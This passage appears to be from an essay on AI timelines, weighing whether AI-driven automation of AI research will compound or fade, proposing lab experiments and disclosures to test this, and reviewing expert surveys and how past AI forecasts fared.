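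Wiblin gives an example of how harder problems can offset much better tools. A researcher told him that some work that took a year of a machine-learning doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Yet the pace of progress stayed roughly constant over that decade. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without a proportional increase in its pace.

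The growth equation used earlier for AI research shows how quickly a one-time gain could fade. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and that research effort grows just fast enough to maintain this. If AI then doubles research effort once, software progress immediately doubles in speed. Six months later it is only 41% faster than the original rate, and after a year only 20%, because the laboratory has reached harder problems sooner. To keep progress at double the original rate, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold.

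Companies have recently increased their use of AI much faster than that. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from moving chips to a new use, which can continue only until companies have no more to spare, and at most until the share reaches 100%.

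After that, the amount of AI labour will depend on the supply of chips and on how efficiently models use them. If computing power grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has recently, and efficiency threefold, AI labour would grow twelvefold a year. That could sustain a doubled pace if AI labour made up nearly all research effort and chips for experiments didn't run short. But part of the growth would come from buying more chips, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. If growth in chip supply slowed around 2030, the pace would slow too unless better software made up the difference.

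METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Experiments inside laboratories

The best way to find out whether chips will become the bottleneck is to vary the number researchers have. Ho and Whitfill propose that a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute for the same research problem and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, perhaps using AI agents in place of extra people to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

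Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. The table shows research effort relative to its starting level, using the earlier formula with equal weights on researchers and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 0.43 |

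A manager can't reliably tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain. Increasing the number of researchers a hundredfold would make the two cases much easier to tell apart, and AI agents may make such an experiment affordable. Cutting compute to a tenth would also be informative and wouldn't require extra researchers.

Output that doubled and then levelled off would favour the gradual view over the compounding view, and a continued rise would do the opposite. The tasks would need to include research whose results hold up in the largest models, because agents could look very productive at improving small models while finding little that works at full scale.

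AI companies could measure how much each gain in capability adds to their research by giving a new model to only some teams, chosen at random. The same trial would suit software firms. The results would show whether the feedback loop has reached the 15% threshold. If the gain stayed small over several releases, that would favour the gradual view. If each release added more than the last, the compounding view would become more plausible, even while the gains remained below the threshold.

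### Figures the companies could publish

Companies could release other useful data without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving inside laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI workers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found almost no data on how much companies spend running AI for research. Without that data, an analyst can't tell whether progress has sped up because AI became better or because the company used far more of it.

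A jump in annual efficiency growth from threefold to ninefold, while staff numbers and computing power grew no faster than before, would be strong evidence for compounding. If growth stayed near threefold despite a huge increase in AI labour, harder problems or scarce chips would be offsetting the extra effort, as gradualists expect.

AI's share of technical advances would be more informative than its share of code. If AI wrote 95% of the code but people devised nearly all the methods used in the next model, AI would be a powerful tool, but researchers' judgement would still limit progress. If AI also went from devising a few per cent of the successful methods to devising most of them, it would be taking over the part of the work at which Kirgis and colleagues found it weakest. Someone other than the model would have to decide which methods mattered and who had devised them.

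Two further indicators are capital's share of research spending and how researchers divide their time. A rising capital share could mean that AI workers were replacing people, which would favour the compounding view, or that experiments were becoming more expensive, which would favour the gradual one. To distinguish the two, companies would need to report the compute used to run AI workers separately from the compute used for experiments. Time records would help show which tasks still need people. If researchers moved from programming to choosing experiments, and then spent less time on that too, automation would be reaching the harder tasks. If supervision instead took up more and more of their week, their time would still limit the pace of research.

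Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports of such figures, because present rules either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could repeat METR's assessment in October 2027. If Anthropic's pace had by then fallen back towards its old rate, or stayed at double only because the company kept using many times more AI, that would support the gradual view. If the pace had reached four times the old rate without staff or computing power growing any faster, compounding would be the best explanation, at least for tasks that a computer can check.

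## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

AI companies can measure how fast their systems improve, but not how much further the systems must improve to do everything better than people, so forecasters often ask experts to estimate it. The answers range from a few years to several centuries, and much of the variation comes from which experts answer and exactly what they are asked.

### Hanson's extrapolation

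The longest estimates come from Robin Hanson's method. He asks researchers how far their own subfield of AI has moved towards human ability in the past 20 years, then assumes the pace will stay the same. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance will take 400 years, so 380 remain.

Hanson put this question to about 15 experts between 2012 and 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, including 5% for reasoning by analogy, 20% for natural language and less than 1% for robotic grasping. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the median answer implied that human-level AI was 372 years away as of 2020.

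In a larger survey in 2016, machine-learning researchers answered much the same question, and the median of 107 answers implied only 36 years, or 2056, so the method doesn't always give centuries. Respondents asked directly when human-level AI would arrive also gave a median date of 2056. Hanson suggested that the results differed because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the median was 142 years for the eight people with that much experience and 24 years for researchers with less than ten years' experience.

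Hanson trusts the veterans because, he told AI Impacts, people who have seen many problems and techniques can list the simplifications that made an impressive demonstration possible. Newcomers are more likely to think that a machine that wins at Go can soon do anything, as researchers in the 1960s thought about chess. But veterans may also give low estimates of progress because the 20 years they look back on include a long slow period. Two-thirds of those who answered in 2016 said that progress in their field was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson.

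Critics also object that the method extrapolates from elapsed time and ignores the resources researchers had. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about a thousandfold in 20 years. Another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. That factor alone far exceeds 10⁴⁵, Erdil's upper limit for the number of operations evolution used to produce the brain. Taken literally, the extrapolation implies that human-level AI needs vastly more computation than evolution used.

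The critics conclude that experts' percentages must rise much faster near the end, as savings do when they compound. If $1,000 grows by 10% a year, it takes 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of the way to $1 million, and only 24 more to reach $1 million. After the first 48 years, Hanson's method would give a remaining wait of more than 400 years.

This objection is strong only if computing power is the main thing AI lacks. If researchers don't know how to build human-level AI, even unlimited computing power might not be enough. Hanson has also expressed his estimate in terms of economic growth. At its present rate, the world economy would double about 20 times in three centuries. If it doubled every month, the same progress would take less than two years. On that reading, he is predicting how much the economy must grow first, and the date depends on how fast it grows.

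One of the survey's answers already looks wrong. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that work on language had covered 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, it would reach human ability in about 2196. Few users of today's chatbots would say that the chatbots have only just passed 10% of human ability with language.

Hanson gave his median of 2150 when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, and offered to bet that human-level AI would not arrive within 30 years. In 1983 he had left graduate school for Silicon Valley because new demonstrations had wrongly convinced him that AI was close. He now prefers to track how much the world pays for AI compared with human work, a share he described as very low and rising very slowly. The share is still low, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about a thousandth of world output, but it is no longer rising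 slowly, so by his own measure the case for 2150 is weaker than when he made it.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of the researchers when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found a year before.

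The other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast did not give this a 50% chance until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then sit unused for generations.

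The survey questions behind the 2047 and 2116 dates both told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nonetheless more or less treats 2047 as the capability date and 2116 as the replacement date, explaining that the later date also requires economic deployment. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, as Grace and her colleagues suggest, but the survey doesn't show how many.

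The order of the questions may matter as well. People who forecast when all occupations would be automated had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that machines would take over late. Picturing a surgeon at work brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Hanson argued similarly in 2019 that people who think abstractly trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. He therefore distrusts the earlier dates, but it is equally possible that people who picture particular jobs find it hard to imagine how machines could do them.

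When asked which jobs AI would automate last, researchers most often named computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. This also bears on the compounding view. They may know better than outsiders how hard that work is to automate, as Erdil would expect. But they may also overrate how hard it is compared with other work, because people see the difficulties of their own jobs more clearly than those of other people's.

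The format of the question also affects the forecast date. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The others gave its probability by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first format gave a median wait of 17 years and the second 34. Because the second format usually stopped at 50 years ahead, a date as late as 2116 depends on the curve that the researchers fitted to each person's answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting these curves and combining them both require judgement.

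The 69-year gap is therefore a poor estimate of how long adoption will take. It is better to specify what AI can do and then ask what would happen to jobs, as did a survey described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. One of its scenarios for 2030 included AI that completes years of research in days. Even in that scenario, economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from about 62% to 59%. They seem to think the replacement of workers can lag far behind capability, at least for a few years.

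### The latest forecasts

The next survey in the same series came out in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The organisers invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and used 1,580 responses, all of which predate the coding agents that changed many programmers' minds a year later.

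The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of general forecasting. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, expected that agreement in 2050.

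| Who answered, and when | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |
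| Experts on the Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |

The panel's dates in the table look earlier than they should because they leave out the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the event becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, based on a rough interpolation between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. That is later than the researchers' date for machines better at every task, even though the panel's definition excludes physical work.

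Part of the reason may be that panelists have to predict what other panelists will say. Someone could think that AGI will exist in 2040 but that the panel will argue about it until 2050. The Institute reworded its report on a similar question because of a reader's criticism, which is recorded in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute had presented a forecast of how many panelists would choose a scenario as if it were the probability of the scenario itself.

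Metaculus users are far more optimistic about AI, but their definition of a general system is easier to meet than superiority at every task. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that shows how much the definition matters. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought both that it required one and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

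Few surveys ask about the feedback loop. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mostly agreed about the path, on which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed widely about when and how fast this would happen.

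### How earlier predictions turned out

Optimists have long predicted human-level AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Others who used Moravec's approach of comparing computers with brains have done better so far. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, and argues that such forecasts have held up surprisingly well. But those dates have not arrived, and people remember these two forecasters partly because their predictions still look possible.

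Recent forecasts are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but much too low on one that tests cybersecurity skills. The forecasters underestimated revenue by even more, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

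The people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about how far AI still has to go, so good benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

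The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its results mostly support him, except on revenue, which grew faster than either group expected.

The expert panel has also been too cautious about benchmarks. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030. That is fewer than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take about ten months even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The 2030 forecast therefore now requires progress to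 slow sharply.

The experts Grace and her colleagues surveyed were similarly cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems good enough for today's top journals. Less than three years later, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. This result makes their forecast of 2045 look very late, though a single result doesn't mean that AI can do such work routinely.

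*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI fully automates programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. According to the project's self-assessment, AI has progressed at roughly 65 to 75% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held for the whole scenario, superintelligence would arrive between late 2028 and the spring of 2029. But the assessment covers only the opening of the scenario, when progress is still fairly ordinary, and doesn't test the feedback loop that sharply accelerates progress in 2027.

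One early prediction about AI speeding up AI development has done quite well. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of about 1.5 in early 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI had sped up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.8 by October, though METR measured progress differently.

### Who changed their minds

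Lifland said that the scenario's timing matched the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had become somewhat later by publication. In December 2025 the group delayed its forecast for the full automation of programming by another three to five years, to about 2032. Most of the change came from a better model rather than disappointing results. The earlier model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming.

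That correction supports part of the gradual view, since it weakens the early feedback loop. It also made the forecasters less certain than their scenario suggests. Lifland gave a 10% chance that programming would be automated by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition still favoured an earlier date, but he was mostly deferring to the model.

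Many programmers, including Karpathy, moved the other way in the same month. In October he had thought AI agents would take a decade to work properly, but by December he was comparing their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin attributes such reversals to Claude Opus 4.5, which made few enough mistakes that giving it a well-specified task was finally quicker than doing it by hand. He had been preparing an episode on why timelines were getting longer, and the mood had reversed by the time he published it.

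Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at about the same rate for more than a year. Karpathy could reasonably change his mind about agents without any change in the pace of progress, because a small improvement can turn an annoying tool into a useful one. Someone forecasting when AI will be better than humans at everything should react less strongly to the new agents, because they did not show how much longer AI would take to surpass humans at management or plumbing.

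### Selection and self-interest

The 421 forecasters and the researchers surveyed in December 2024 considered almost the same definition of high-level machine intelligence at about the same time. Half of the forecasters expected it by 2030, while the researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2042. The two surveys combined answers differently, but recruitment probably explains much of the gap. The forecasters came mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter, and three-quarters of them saw at least a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

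The surveys of researchers have a different weakness. They probably include too few of the people who have used the newest models, because leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where the organisers find people to invite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but that check can't correct for people who were never invited.

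Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the American public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers thought so about their own work.

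Anthropic's employees have better information than the public, but they also chose to join a company whose founders expect powerful AI soon, and many will become richer if investors agree. A survey can't show how much each of these influences their forecasts. Some people with a financial interest in automation still expect it to be slow. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and he expects full automation of remote work to take decades.

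Forecasters also don't reach their conclusions independently. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten puts a 25% chance on AI that can do most knowledge jobs arriving after 2045, partly because intelligent people such as Narayanan and Kapoor think long timelines are plausible. It is sensible for him to take their views into account, but treating his forecast as further support for theirs would count some of the same evidence twice.

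### Questions that could separate the camps

Expert opinion is most useful where there are no measurements. No benchmark shows how well skill at programming carries over to running a hospital, so someone has to judge how closely the two are related. Experienced researchers may also know of obstacles that nobody has measured. But when a survey's median date moves by 13 years in one year, it deserves little weight by itself, especially compared with a measured trend.

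Forecasters could earn more trust by predicting results that arrive soon and on which people with short and long timelines disagree. Benchmark scores are a poor choice because Erdil can expect them to rise as quickly as Lifland does. Forecasters could instead predict the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents will complete 80% of the time in October 2028, how many finished releases each developer will publish, or whether a shop run by AI will make a profit. If people with long timelines predicted these results more accurately for several years, their later dates would deserve more weight than the dates given by people who had only been right about test scores.
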